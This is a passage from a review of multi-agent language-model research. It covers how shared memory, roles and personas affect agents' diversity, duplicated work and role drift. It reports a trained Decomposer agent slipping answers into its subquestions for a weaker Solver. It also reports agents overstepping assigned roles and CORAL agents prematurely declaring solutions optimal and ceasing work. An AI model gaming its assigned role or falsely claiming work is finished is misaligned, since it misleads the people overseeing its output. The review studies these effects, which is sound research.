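| Team | Effective number of ideas | Share of the largest group | Improvements found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten specialists with a shared log | 134.8 | 3.5% | 16 |
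| Ten specialists without it | 121.7 | 2.5% | 3 |
| Ten identical agents with a shared log | 41.1 | 12.0% | 10 |
| One agent | 61.9 | 17.5% | 14 |

The specialists had 11% more ideas with the log, but their largest group was also slightly bigger. Because each condition was run only once and the measure depends on wording, this is weak evidence that the log widened the search, though better evidence that it did not narrow the search much. Ideas that more than one specialist proposed accounted for 19 of the 200 attempts both with and without the log.

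The log had a much bigger effect on how often the agents failed. Without it, 61.5% of attempts exceeded the time limit for testing the model, compared with 19.0% with it. The best program was already close to the limit, and agents that couldn't read about earlier attempts kept pushing it over. Their experiments failed for the same reason even when they worded their hypotheses differently. None of their last 125 attempts produced an improvement.

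Giving the agents different roles affected variety more than the log did. Ten identical agents with a shared log produced fewer distinct ideas than one agent making all 200 attempts. But Ning and colleagues did not run identical agents without a log, so it is unclear whether the log narrowed their search or kept them from being even more alike. Running that comparison would be especially informative because identical agents have the strongest common prior.

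### One lineage in twelve days

In the longest of these runs, agents with a shared log searched very narrowly. In *Agora* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), 13 agents worked for nearly 12 days with no assigned roles and no planner. They had to set the weights of a small language model by drawing on 141 models that others had already trained, without doing any training themselves. The log was a repository in Git, a version-control system, and every contribution linked to the work it built on. The agents published 1,703 contributions and lowered the score from 3.39 to 1.899 bits per byte.

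Those links form one long chain of successive leaders, with short side branches that agents soon abandoned. Other agents followed up on 194 of the 232 record-setting contributions within six hours. The first 18 scored contributions accounted for about 98% of the total improvement, and the remaining 1,106 added about 0.03.

The agents had good reason to follow such a strong early lead, so their concentration on it does not prove that they copied blindly. However, they later described the approach as a local optimum, meaning that small changes no longer helped but a different approach might do better.

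The concentration of the search is hard to measure because the result depends on the similarity threshold. Zhang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.80, which put more than a third of all activity in one group, but at 0.90 the largest group would have held only about 8%. The chain of links is firmer evidence because it does not depend on a threshold. Agora shows that agents can read a detailed shared log and still crowd into one line of work. It cannot show that the log caused the crowding, because there was no matching run without one.

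### Duplicated work despite shared notes

Agents can also repeat each other's work despite sharing a log. In *Stateless Language Agents*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) examined runs of CORAL, a system whose agents choose their own experiments and share discoveries through a persistent memory. In one run, the agents were rewriting a software library in assembly language. Two of them started from the same version, built the same feature and got the same score. They then overlapped on the next feature, although one had posted a note claiming it.

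Another CORAL run made its last improvement after 231 million tokens of a billion-token budget. Agents then kept declaring their solutions optimal, and 98% of the final 1,500 sessions made no tool calls. CORAL resumes each agent's own conversation after a restart, so an agent that had decided to stop read that decision again. The agents' private histories seem to have held them back, even though they also had access to shared discoveries. These individual runs illustrate failures but don't show how often they happen.

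AutoScientists had similar trouble when the researchers switched off discussion but kept the best program, the results, the dead ends and the queue of planned experiments. Different teams tested the same ranges of settings, and the system needed about 1.85 times as many experiments as a comparable full run.

A list of failed directions does not supply new ideas either. Gao and colleagues gave a single agent the best program from an earlier team run and the file of failed directions. The agent kept adjusting settings that were already close to their best values and found no improvement in 100 experiments. A full team with the same program and file found seven improvements in 93 experiments. One of the seven was a change the single agent never proposed.

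### Fewer kinds of formula

The clearest case of agents searching more narrowly when they can read each other's answers comes from *The Weight of Teamwork* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave agents five rows of data and asked for the formula behind them. The agents ran on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, and made 50 attempts at each of 100 problems. In the team conditions, five agents made ten of these attempts each. Every agent could read its own earlier answers, and the conditions differed in which other answers it could read.

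The researchers counted the distinct forms of formula that the agents produced for each problem. They also counted the problems on which one form made up at least 80% of the attempts.

| Arrangement | What an agent reads besides its own answers | Median number of forms | Problems dominated by one form |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Nothing | 2 | 81 |
| Five independent agents | Nothing | 8.5 | 0 |
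| Five, fully connected | All the others' answers from the previous round | 7 | 46 |
| Five, around a central agent | The central agent's latest answer (the central agent reads everyone's) | 5 | 56 |
| Five, in a ring | The latest answer of the agent before it | 2 | 72 |

The median number of forms fell only from 8.5 with independent agents to 7 with fully connected agents. But one form dominated 46 problems when agents were fully connected and none when they were independent. The number of forms, a Hill number of order 0, does not reflect this dominance because it ignores how common each form is.

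Suppose a connected team makes 50 attempts using seven forms, and 40 of the attempts use the same form. In another team, five agents each use a different preferred form eight times, and the remaining ten attempts are spread over four other forms. The teams use similar numbers of forms, seven and nine, but their inverse Simpson indices are about 1.5 and 7.2.

Agents in the ring lost the most variety, even though each read only one other agent's answer. They took turns, so an answer could spread around much of the team within one round, whereas fully connected agents all answered at once. The experiment changed both the timing and the connections, so it can't separate their effects.

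The loss of variety did not always lead to worse formulas. When the researchers picked, from all 50 attempts, the formula that best fitted the five rows, fully connected and independent teams did about equally well on new data, while teams in a ring did worse. Across the conditions, Shi and colleagues found no consistent link between the number of forms and the quality of the result. The small model was also poor at the task. Five independent agents did better than always guessing the average on only 19 of the 100 problems.

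Agents in this experiment saw only one another's recent answers and had no lasting log, which could have affected the results. When the researchers chose the best-fitting formula from the final round alone, fully connected teams did clearly worse than independent ones. Some connected teams had evidently found better formulas earlier and moved away from them, and a log would have kept those formulas available.

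### The first hour of Athanor

When agents share a log, their early agreement can look like copying even if the log didn't cause it. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four Claude Opus 5.5 agents 104 hours to turn a raw language model into a general assistant. Each agent had its own eight-GPU server and could read its teammates' files, results and journals. Within the first hour, every agent had assembled a training set of roughly 300,000 to 600,000 examples. In each of the four sets, 76% to 87% of the public data came from the same collection of worked reasoning, AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled.

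The log could have caused this only if at least some agents read about a teammate's choice before making their own. They could not have been copying a choice because it had scored well. Each agent's first full training run took 4.4 to 8.5 hours, so no agent could have seen in the first hour how a model fully trained on this collection performed.

The agents could at most have read each other's plans. They could see notes and data-building programs in their teammates' workspaces, and the journal recorded every request before work on it began. The campaign's transcripts contain the full text of every session, so they can show whether an agent opened any of these before choosing its data, which timing alone can't.

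Zhou and colleagues attribute the agreement to a common prior, since the four agents were copies of one model. This is plausible, but the agents also had the same one-sentence goal, starter code and pool of public datasets. They were also barred from using a stronger model to write training examples, which made a large collection of ready-made reasoning attractive. Running four agents that can't read each other's work would be a direct test. If all four still picked this collection, the shared log would not be needed to explain the choice.

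Sharing clearly influenced the agents' later work. Agent 3 noticed that its model fell into repetitive loops, so it changed how the model generated answers during training. Agent 4 adopted the change, and its model scored 61.7, compared with 49.7 for Agent 3's model before the change. After hour 21, every new best model combined training by several agents.

The agents tried two alternatives to the common recipe, but dropped each after one round of experiments because it scored lower. They never compared two data sources under otherwise identical conditions, so a new approach had to compete almost at once with a recipe that the whole team had been improving. Even if the common prior caused the initial agreement, a shared record of scores could have helped preserve it.

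### Reading the log to copy or to avoid

These studies probably disagree partly because their agents used the log for different purposes. AutoScientists has explicit rules against repetition. Its analysts check which settings no agent has varied yet, and when they propose two experiments, these must explore different directions. They may not return to a range in the dead-end registry unless they explain what will be different. The specialists in the study by Ning and colleagues received a list of failed ideas from their own field, and ASCollab's reviewers rewarded originality.

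Agora's instructions led agents towards existing work by telling them to read a summary of the log, pick an earlier contribution, make one change to it and publish the result. Agents could also have used the log's failures and untested hypotheses to find something new, but the task rewarded a lower score, and modifying the current best contribution was the obvious way to get one.

These systems fit the copying and avoidance rules described earlier for the forecasting team. The fit is only suggestive, because the systems also differ in their models, tasks and team sizes. A direct test would keep the team and the log the same and change only the instruction about how to use the log.

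Agents can also use the log to build on each other's findings. In ASCollab, one agent extended another's finding about two genes in kidney cancer into a broader hypothesis involving three other genes. A measure that compares topics might count the two as similar, although the second added something new.

### Plans, claims and results

A log that contains only finished results can't prevent two agents from running the same experiment at the same time. This matters more when experiments are slow. In AutoScientists, a training run takes five minutes, so a result soon reaches the other agents. In Athanor, four agents could each have spent most of a working day on the same idea before any of them had a score to report.

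Entries about plans close this gap if agents respect them. The note in CORAL did not stop a second agent from working on the same feature. AutoScientists is stricter and requires an agent to claim an experiment from its team's queue before running it. If two agents try to update the queue at once, the software rejects the update based on the outdated version, so two agents can't claim the same entry. Two teams can still queue equivalent experiments, as happened when the researchers switched off discussion.

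Agora had a label for work in progress, and eight of its agents could also see which programs their neighbours were running. Even so, 523 pairs of contributions from different agents had identical scores, and in 76% of these pairs the agents published within an hour of each other. Some of these pairs may reflect agents duplicating work at the same time, but identical scores can also come from deliberate checks or different methods.

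A drawback of visible plans is that agents can copy an idea before there is any evidence that it works. This is why the journals in Athanor do not establish what caused the early agreement.

### Ranking by score

With a leaderboard, every agent sees the same result to improve next. Improving the leading result can be best for each agent but not for the team, as in the Shared Discovery Paradox.

Other systems counter this by separating agents into "islands" or forcing restarts, but Agora's developers changed what the log displayed. On the sixth day, they added a summary of how concentrated the search was, along with suggestions from neglected areas. They also told eight of the agents to read this first and to prefer other areas if the largest group accounted for more than 30% of activity.

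The next day, 86% of these agents' contributions mentioned the new displays, up from under 1%. Less than two hours after the restart, an agent that cited the summary got a useful result from a part of the model that the leading solutions had left unused. About an hour later, another agent added this part to the leading solution and set a new record.

Zhang and colleagues changed the display and the instructions together, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated. The changes brought neglected ideas into the leading solution but produced no lasting alternative to it, because the new idea became the next step in the same lineage.

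### Counting agents or teams

Measuring diversity per agent instead of per team can reverse the conclusion. In the formula experiment, about 82% of the independent agents used one form for at least 80% of their own attempts, compared with 81% of agents in the one-agent condition. Teams of independent agents were still varied because different agents settled on different forms, as when each private store in the urn model locks in its own strategy.

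In AutoScientists, the result also depends on when researchers measure diversity. Over the first two experiments, the isolated agents look nearly identical. Their final programs look diverse, while agents in the full team all build on one shared program by design. Researchers who compared only attempts would conclude that sharing reduced duplication, while those who compared only final programs would conclude that it reduced diversity.

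The effect of a shared log also depends on how alike the agents would be without it. Isolated agents in ASCollab and AutoScientists repeated one another a lot, so a shared record could remove much duplication. Independent agents in the formula experiment already produced varied answers, so there was more variety for contact to reduce. A team whose members make the same first move when isolated is therefore more likely to gain variety from a shared log than one whose members already start differently.

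## Whether agents with different roles become alike

Developers often try to keep a team varied by giving its members different roles. In experiments by Ning and colleagues, ten specialists sharing a log produced about three times as many distinct ideas as ten identical agents sharing one. But agents do not always keep to their roles, and the term "role collapse" can refer to three separate events. Suppose A plans the forecasting team's work, B writes the programs and C checks them.

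- **Role drift:** an agent stops doing its assigned job. C rewrites B's program instead of checking it.
- **Duplicated work:** two agents do the same job. A works out the whole solution while planning, and B works it out again.
- **Matching judgements:** agents with different personas reach the same verdict. A, B and C review the forecast as an engineer, a manager and a customer, and all of them rate it 4 out of 5.

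Any of these can happen without the others. If A and B swap jobs, both have drifted from their roles, but neither duplicates the other's work. The three reviewers might argue faithfully from their assigned viewpoints and still give the same rating.

### Measuring role drift

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Role Consistency in Multi-Agent Collaboration via Quantitative Role Clarity*, propose a score for how well agents keep to their roles. They tested it on ChatDev, a simulated software company whose agents have jobs such as chief executive and chief product officer. They embed everything agent $i$ did and the description of each role $j$, and calculate the cosine similarity $s_{ij}$ between the two. They then turn each agent's similarities into shares that add up to 1:

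$$p_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}$$

A lower value of the setting $\tau$ exaggerates small differences in similarity. If every agent matched only its own role, the table of shares $P$ would be the identity matrix $I$, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The role-clarity score measures how close the team comes to this:

$$C=\frac{1}{1+\|P-I\|_F}$$

The norm $\|P-I\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $P-I$. A team in which each agent matches its own role perfectly scores 1. If two agents are equally close to both roles, every entry differs from the ideal by 0.5, so the norm is 1 and the score is 0.5. If the two agents swap roles completely, the norm is 2 and the score is 0.33, even though they still do different work. The score therefore measures drift from assigned roles and is a poor guide to how alike the agents are.

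The score also depends heavily on $\tau$. If two agents each have a similarity of 0.8 to their own role and 0.6 to the other agent's role, the score is 0.53 when $\tau$ is 1 and 0.81 when $\tau$ is 0.1. Team size matters too, because five agents equally close to all five roles score only 0.33.

Zhou and colleagues used the same similarities to train two small open models to stay in role. With Qwen2.5 7B, the score rose from 0.53 to 0.91, and the rate at which agents overstepped their roles fell from 46.4% to 8.4%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the score rose from 0.50 to 0.85 and the rate fell from 43.4% to 0.2%. Large gains were likely because the training rewarded a match between behaviour and role and used only conversations without overstepping. Task success improved much less, from 67.7% to 69.1% with Qwen and from 61.7% to 67.6% with Llama.

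An agent can also resemble its role description just by using the right vocabulary. A stronger test is whether the agent does what the role is for. *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* (Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker, 2026) applied this test to two systems trained by rewarding correct final answers. One contained a Reader whose job was to answer questions from a retrieved passage. The researchers altered passages to imply the opposite answer, for example by moving Mount Diablo from California to Nevada. The Reader's answers matched the altered passages 86% of the time before this training and 54% afterwards. A Reader that ignored the passages would have matched them 51% of the time.

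The other system had a Decomposer that was supposed to split a question into smaller ones for a much weaker Solver. The share of these smaller questions that already contained the answer rose from 14% to 60%. Accuracy improved in both systems, so it did not reveal the drift. When Cao and colleagues penalised the Decomposer for leaving its role, 86% of this system's accuracy gain disappeared.

The agents had no store of past work. The reward was the same whichever agent found the answer, so training shifted the work to the agent best able to do it. Researchers testing whether shared memory causes drift should therefore keep the models' weights fixed during the comparison.

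### What happens without role instructions

*Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) studied duplicated work in teams of a Planner, an Executor and a Reviewer that solved competition mathematics problems. One model played all three agents. In the control, all three received the same prompt, which told each agent that it was one of three working on the problem together. The agents still acted in the same order, read the same shared history and had the same limit of six cycles. The researchers counted how often all three agents gave their own final answer in the first cycle.

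| Model | With role instructions | Without them (two runs) |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31B | 0% | 97.6% and 97.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12.0% | 84.6% and 88.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 87.2% and 90.0% |

The two runs without roles differed only in whether agents later received feedback on their answers, which could not affect the first cycle. A logging fault removed much of gpt-oss-120b's working from the records, mainly in the runs without roles. In first cycles unaffected by the fault, this model's figures were 82.1% without roles and 11.8% with them, so the missing text does not explain the difference.

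Shared memory doesn't explain this change either. Most of it came from the Planner. With gpt-oss-120b, the Planner gave an answer in 18.3% of first cycles when the agents had roles and 89.8% when they didn't. The Planner acts first, so it has no teammates' messages to read on its first turn. Its role prompt had forbidden it to calculate or answer, whereas the common prompt asked every agent for its current best answer. The agents mostly followed their instructions in both versions, and the division of labour disappeared because those instructions no longer assigned them different work.

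The common prompt asked for answers, so giving one is weak evidence that an agent duplicated another's work. Yang and colleagues have a better measure, the Jaccard overlap between the numbers in the Planner's messages and those in the Executor's. They subtract the overlap between messages about different problems, since that much would occur anyway. The remainder rose from 0.16 with roles to 0.45 without them for gemma-4, and from 0.15 to 0.43 for Llama-3.3. Without roles, the Planner and the Executor were evidently doing many of the same calculations. But fewer than 1% of these models' first cycles contained two identical messages, so a search for copied text would have missed the duplication.

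The duplicated work did not make the team's first answer less accurate. Accuracy was the same with and without roles for gemma-4, about the same for Llama-3.3, and five percentage points higher without roles for gpt-oss-120b.

Teams without roles recovered more often from a wrong first answer. With gemma-4, they went on to solve 61% of these problems, compared with 22% for teams with roles. In teams with roles, the Reviewer often refused to approve another answer, so the team received less feedback from an evaluator that knew the solution. When the researchers kept the roles but had the team submit an answer in every cycle, the recovery rate on a sample of 400 problems rose from 20% to 61%. The teams without roles therefore seem to have benefited from submitting more often, not from doing the same work twice.

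In another version, the message format had no place for the Planner to put an answer, and the Planner never gave one. A language-model judge still found no real division of labour in 7% to 19% of the first cycles it examined. An agent can still work out a solution when the format prevents it from stating one.

### Different personas, similar judgements

Personas are supposed to make agents judge things differently. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Chameleon's Limit* with 1,144 personas, each combining attributes such as age, country, politics and hobbies from a list of 26 kinds. Eight models each played every persona, completing a 44-question personality questionnaire, judging 131 moral dilemmas and writing short self-introductions. The researchers compared the models' questionnaire answers with those of 2,058 people.

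They treat each set of questionnaire answers as a point in a space with 44 dimensions and measure three properties of the resulting cloud of points:

- Coverage is the fraction of people who have at least one persona nearby, where "nearby" depends on the distance to that person's closest human neighbours.
- Uniformity compares the distances between personas with their distances from random points. It is about 0.5 for an irregular scatter and approaches 1 when the personas form tight clusters.
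- Complexity estimates in how many independent directions neighbouring points vary.

They also calculate the inverse Simpson index for each question, which gives the effective number of answers in use on its five-point scale.

| Population | Coverage | Uniformity | Complexity | Effective answers per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | 3.69 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 2.98 |
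| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 3.23 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 1.36 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 4.49 |

CoSER-Llama-8B, a model trained for role-play, answered "3" to 83.7% of the questions. MiniMax-M2-Her, by contrast, gave varied and evenly scattered answers, and a single diversity score would have ranked it first. But its answers were mostly unlike those of real people, and its personas barely expressed their assigned traits. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 hardly improved any model's coverage or complexity.

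A model's result on one task poorly predicts its result on another. On the moral dilemmas, CoSER-Llama-8B used more of the scale than any other model, with 4.27 effective answers. Qwen3-4B had only 1.20, and all its personas gave the same answer to 17 of the 131 dilemmas. A team of reviewers therefore needs testing on the kind of judgement it will make.

Agents that stay in character can still differ from one another in unrealistic ways. Xiao and colleagues assigned each persona a low, neutral or high level of every personality trait and checked whether its answers matched. In the models whose answers matched best, the high and low groups were more than six standard deviations apart, while a gap of two counts as huge in research on people. Each agent would pass a test for role drift, but the population would consist of groups with exaggerated traits.

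The personas never interacted and shared no memory, so the similarity came from the models and how they handled the persona descriptions. Most of the models in this study had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and none was a general-purpose model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Collapse may therefore be less severe in the strongest current systems.

### Experts, juniors and hierarchy

Assigning agents different fields of expertise can also fail to make their ideas more varied. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* compares research proposals from five kinds of team. Groups of early-career researchers produced the most diverse proposals, with a Vendi Score of 8.08, and teams of experts from different fields produced the least diverse, with a score of 4.65. A language-model judge rated the experts' proposals slightly higher for overall quality, at 8.50 out of 10 against 7.88.

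The paper attributes the narrow range to authority, with agents deferring to experts and settling on safe, general ideas. But these scores measure diversity between runs. A biologist, an economist and an engineer could each contribute something distinct in every run, yet every run could end with a similar blend of the three. The score would then be low because the team combined its roles consistently, even though the roles remained distinct.

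When all agents took part as equals, teams of senior researchers produced more varied proposals than teams of first-year students (scores of 3.13 and 2.24), so expertise alone does not reduce diversity. The paper's conclusion is that expertise reduces diversity only in combination with hierarchy. This is doubtful, because one of the five kinds of team was a hierarchy of senior, mid-career and junior researchers, and its proposals were among the more varied. Groups of juniors scored 8.08 in one experiment and 2.24 in the other, so the set-up or the scoring must have differed in some way besides seniority.

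### Memories written for another role

A shared memory could weaken roles if agents retrieve advice meant for another agent. For example, a tester that reads a programmer's notes might start adding features. Wu and colleagues use this to explain the results of their comparison of private, shared and hybrid stores. Agents running on Qwen3-32B worked through a series of 100 coding tasks. They stored a record of each task after finishing it, and after every five tasks the system condensed the successful records into general procedures. The first row of the table shows results for the same model without memory.

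| Memory | Task score | Communication score | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.24 | 44.23 | 48.01 |
| Private | 49.68 | 46.69 | 49.43 |
| Shared | 46.79 | 45.96 | 48.62 |
| Hybrid | 46.52 | 40.32 | 46.92 |

Agents with private stores scored best on every measure, but Wu and colleagues inferred the reason from these scores. They did not measure whether agents with a shared store duplicated more work or left their roles more often.

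Procedures from other roles might explain why agents with hybrid memory and agents with a fully shared store both did worse than agents with private stores. But they can't explain why hybrid memory did worse than full sharing, because agents in both arrangements had the same access to one another's procedures and looked for a procedure before turning to past records.

The ranking also depends on how often the system condenses its records. When it condensed them every 2, 10 or 20 tasks, private stores had long-run averages of 45.07, 46.87 and 47.30, all below the shared store's 48.62. Wu and colleagues tried these other intervals only with private stores. They report no margins of error, so the gap of 0.81 between private and shared stores in the main comparison could be due to chance.

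Their system could provide more direct evidence because it labels every procedure with the agent that created it. Researchers could count how often agents retrieve procedures from other roles and check whether their next actions fit the creator's role better than their own. Not every such procedure would confuse roles. Wu and colleagues print one that assigns the first version of the program to Agent 1, missing functions to Agent 2 and improvements to the remaining agents, which would reinforce their division of labour if all the agents read it.

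*LatentMem* (Fu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "memory homogenization" for designs that give every agent the same memories regardless of its role. Fu, Xue and colleagues argue that this weakens roles and leads agents to make the same mistakes. The term refers to similarity in what agents read, not in how they behave.

In Fu and colleagues' system, all agents draw on one bank of past team records. A small neural network, the composer, combines a retrieved record with a description of the agent's role, so each role receives its own version. The composer's output is a short series of vectors, which the system adds to the agent's input. When plotted, the vectors for different roles formed separate clusters.

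Fu and colleagues then withheld the role descriptions from the composer, so that all agents received identical memories. Scores on KodCode, a set of programming problems, fell by 2.30% in a simple team framework, AutoGen, and by 6.45% in a more complex one, MacNet. This is better evidence than the comparison of stores, because the bank of records stayed the same and only the tailoring to roles changed. It shows that tailored memories can improve results, but not that agents with identical memories behaved more alike, because the study measured team performance and not how much the agents' work overlapped. Withholding the role descriptions also gave the composer less information, which might have made its memories less useful for every agent.

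### Identical agents that specialise

Agents that share a record can also become less alike. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, a shared forum and their own virtual machines, and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and another agent decided which were valid and new. According to Anthropic, the agents built their own tools and "learned to specialize in particular types of vulnerability discovery". Nobody had assigned them specialities. In other tasks, Anthropic reports that identical agents made strikingly similar choices.

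The forum may have helped agents specialise by showing them which kinds of flaw others were already looking for. But they could also have specialised without it. An agent that has built a tool for finding one kind of flaw has good reason to keep using it, and different agents might build different tools by chance, much as private stores in the urn model end up with different strategies.

Anthropic's comparison can't separate these explanations. Using Claude Mythos Preview, the team with a forum found 266 flaws, and a group of independent agents found 21 with about a quarter as many tokens. Only 12 flaws were found by both groups. However, Anthropic had told each independent agent where to search, while the agents with a forum could look anywhere. About half of the forum team's findings came from outside the areas assigned to the independent agents. Within those areas, the two groups found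 about the same number of flaws per token.

Anthropic gives no measure of specialisation, but one would be easy to calculate from the findings. Suppose the team finds nine kinds of flaw equally often. If each agent finds only one kind, the effective number of kinds is 1 for each agent and 9 for the team. If every agent finds all nine kinds equally often, it is 9 for both. Repeating the calculation with agents that can read only their own notes would show how much the forum affected specialisation.

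In a second experiment, Anthropic asked teams to build a fantasy game and varied the instructions. Some teams had to form groups for jobs such as programming and play-testing, some had a chief executive who handed out work, and some received neither instruction. Anthropic found little difference between the teams. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview mostly edited files they had written themselves, so they in effect divided the work by file. Two agents could still duplicate work by writing the same feature in different files.

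*Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (El Kandoussi, 2026) measured how differently agents behaved without assigned roles. Groups planned a food-delivery app in a shared conversation, and two language-model judges marked each message for behaviours such as leading, agreeing and discussing technical design. The average cosine similarity between agents' behaviour profiles was 0.56 in groups of different models and 0.85 in groups of eight copies of one model. All agents in a group read the same conversation, so reading a shared record did not make the mixed groups uniform.

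The mixed groups' differences also depended on a two-line prompt that gave each agent a neutral name and listed the others. Removing the list alone had no effect, but removing the whole prompt raised the similarity to 0.89. Replacing the neutral names with the models' real names raised it to 0.77.

As a control, El Kandoussi also ran the agents alone. Only 4.2% of their messages showed any of the behaviours, compared with 64.3% in groups. El Kandoussi takes this as evidence that the differences arise from interaction. But an agent working alone has no one to lead or agree with, so this control can't show whether the models had different tendencies before they interacted.

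## When and how to share memory without losing diversity

Whether agents do worse by becoming alike depends on the task. A team that has to settle on one file format benefits, while a team looking for an untried method usually does worse. Developers therefore need to decide what their agents should agree on before trying to preserve their differences.

### Tasks that reward agreement

In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) extended the letter-matching game of Ashery and colleagues to networks. Each of 16 agents had three neighbours and kept a private record of its last 2, 5 or 10 encounters. Each of the 432 games lasted 1,600 rounds, and one pair of neighbours played in each round. Four of the eight networks were decentralised, with short paths between agents, and the other four were more clustered, with longer paths.

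Agents with longer memories agreed less often. In decentralised networks, agents that remembered two encounters matched 99.6% of the time by the end, compared with 85.2% for agents that remembered ten. In clustered networks, the rates were 94.2% and 89.1%. Longer memory also left more competing letters in use in both kinds of network, probably because agents held on to letters that their neighbours had dropped.

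With the longest memory, clustered networks settled after about 190 rounds and decentralised ones after 615. But different neighbourhoods in the clustered networks often settled on different letters. Neighbours can match nearly every time while the group remains split, so a team that needs one convention should count how many are still in use.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert did not test agents with a shared store. A common record of the leading letter would probably speed up agreement, since their agents mostly chose what their partners had recently chosen.

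### Tasks that punish agreement

In the Minority Game run by Chong and colleagues, 11 agents won a point in each round for picking the less crowded of two sides and lost one for picking the other. All could see which side had won each of the last three rounds. Since the losers always outnumber the winners, agents choosing by coin toss would each lose an average of 0.25 points per round.

Eleven agents running on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lost 0.26 points, about what they would have lost by tossing coins. Eleven agents running on the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 0.40 because they tended to choose the same side. When six Pro agents played five Flash-Lite agents, the Pro agents lost 0.46 and the Flash-Lite agents lost 0.13. Chong and colleagues ran each set-up only one to three times, so the exact figures are uncertain.

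They also tried giving every agent a private random number to use as it liked. The correlation between Pro agents' choices fell from 0.24 to 0.01 with two of them and from 0.25 to 0.09 with six, but hardly changed with three. The Pro agents did not regain an advantage in any of these groups. Few of them seem to have used the number. The simplest use would be to pick the first side whenever the number was below one half, and only 58% of their choices fitted that rule, against 50% by chance.

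The Pro agents would have needed much more randomness to come out ahead. According to the paper's formula for large populations, when they make up six elevenths of the players, they must replace about 86% of their choices with coin tosses. When agents need to spread out at random, software should probably make the random choice for them.

### Tasks that need spread, or some of both

In a search where one success is enough, agents should try different things, but the goal is not to maximize the difference between them. Suppose three agents each look at two products, with no overlap. Their mean Jaccard distance (one minus the Jaccard index) is 1, and together they cover six products. If each looks at ten products, with four common to all three and no other overlap, the distance falls to 0.75 but the team covers 22 products.

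Agents that are meant to check something independently need stricter separation. Fadel and colleagues advise collecting agents' judgements before they read one another's, because 62% to 69% of the total fall in variance in their groups had happened by round 2. This requires nothing extra, and the agents can still discuss the question afterwards.

Joint work needs agreement on some things and variety in others. Programmers on a joint project must use the same file formats even if they try different algorithms. Questions with a known answer may not need variety. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* suggests that forcing variety on physics or policy questions could make models invent things, although the paper did not test this.

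### Testing entries before sharing them

Developers can screen entries before they reach the common pool. *CoMem* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a private store and adds a common pool that is harder to enter. After each task, an agent writes a few short lessons into its private store. A lesson moves to the pool once the agent has used it in at least three tasks and the average score on those tasks is no lower than the running average for all tasks. Agents delete private lessons that go unused for several tasks in a row.

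The table shows success rates in the AutoGen framework on simulated household tasks and on planning puzzles. In the version with only a pool, lessons entered the pool without passing the test.

| Memory | Household tasks | Planning puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 69.5% |
| Private stores only | 83.6% | 62.4% |
| Common pool only | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Both, with the entry test | 88.8% | 74.4% |

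The full system did best, with a modest increase in tokens. Yu and colleagues argue that ordinary shared memory fails partly because it makes agents alike, but they measured only success, not how similar the agents were. On the planning puzzles, private memory alone did worse than no memory, so poor lessons can apparently do harm even when agents don't share them.

Like any quality filter, the entry test could also reduce variety. An agent may delete a lesson about a rare problem before using it three times, while another lesson can pass just because the agent happened to use it on easy tasks.

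In *Learning to Share*, Fioresi, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to filter what enters shared memory. Three teams of agents work on the same question at once, and the model decides after every step whether to store the result. Other teams see a summary of each stored result and can open the full text. The training rewarded the model for correct final answers and for storing results that other agents opened, and penalised it for storing too much.

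| What enters the common store | AssistantBench score | Time per task | GAIA score | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.0 | 1,389 s | 47.9 | 1,005 s |
| Every step | 23.0 | 784 s | 44.2 | 967 s |
| Steps approved by an untrained model | 25.7 | 856 s | 45.8 | 853 s |
| Steps approved by the trained gate | 26.7 | 882 s | 49.1 | 792 s |

The time saving is more convincing than the gain in accuracy, which was two questions out of 165 on GAIA. The gate stored 84.9% of steps, so it was not very selective. Most of the saving probably comes from avoiding repeated work, such as several teams running the same web search. But a team can adopt another team's mistake, and Fioresi and colleagues did not measure whether the teams' approaches became more alike.

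Agents can also consolidate each user's lessons locally before sharing them. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), this produced a smaller shared pool, used fewer tokens and gave better results than building the pool from raw sessions.

### Giving agents different entries

*RCR-Router* (2025) tags every record in the shared store with a role and a task stage. In each round, it sends each agent the records that suit its role and stage, up to a token limit. This lowers the overlap ratio between roles, but two programmer agents at the same stage would still read mostly the same records.

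Another option is to select entries that differ. CoMem sorts the pool's lessons into groups of similar ones and shows the agent one from each group. Suppose the forecasting team's store holds six entries about trees, two about neural networks and one about regression. The three entries closest to a query might all be about trees, while choosing one from each group would give the agent an entry on each method.

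This gives each agent more varied entries to read, but all the agents may still receive the same three, which would keep the overlap ratio at 1. Giving each agent a different selection would lower the ratio, but some agents might then miss the most useful result. Yu and colleagues did not test their system without this step, so its contribution is unknown.

In *Ask on Demand* (2026), agents share memory only when one of them asks. Three agents work on the same task with separate histories. An agent that needs help writes a request stating what it wants to know, what it already knows and which decision depends on the answer. If a small gate model approves the request, the software finds the agent whose records match it best, and a model answers from those records with exact excerpts. To train the gate, the researchers restored a saved state of the whole team and continued from it both with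 and without an answer to the request.

This study measured diversity, unlike those of CoMem and Learning to Share, by comparing which resources the agents opened, such as product pages. The success rates below are for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the larger of two open models.

| Arrangement | AppWorld (tasks across several apps) | WebShop (online shopping) |
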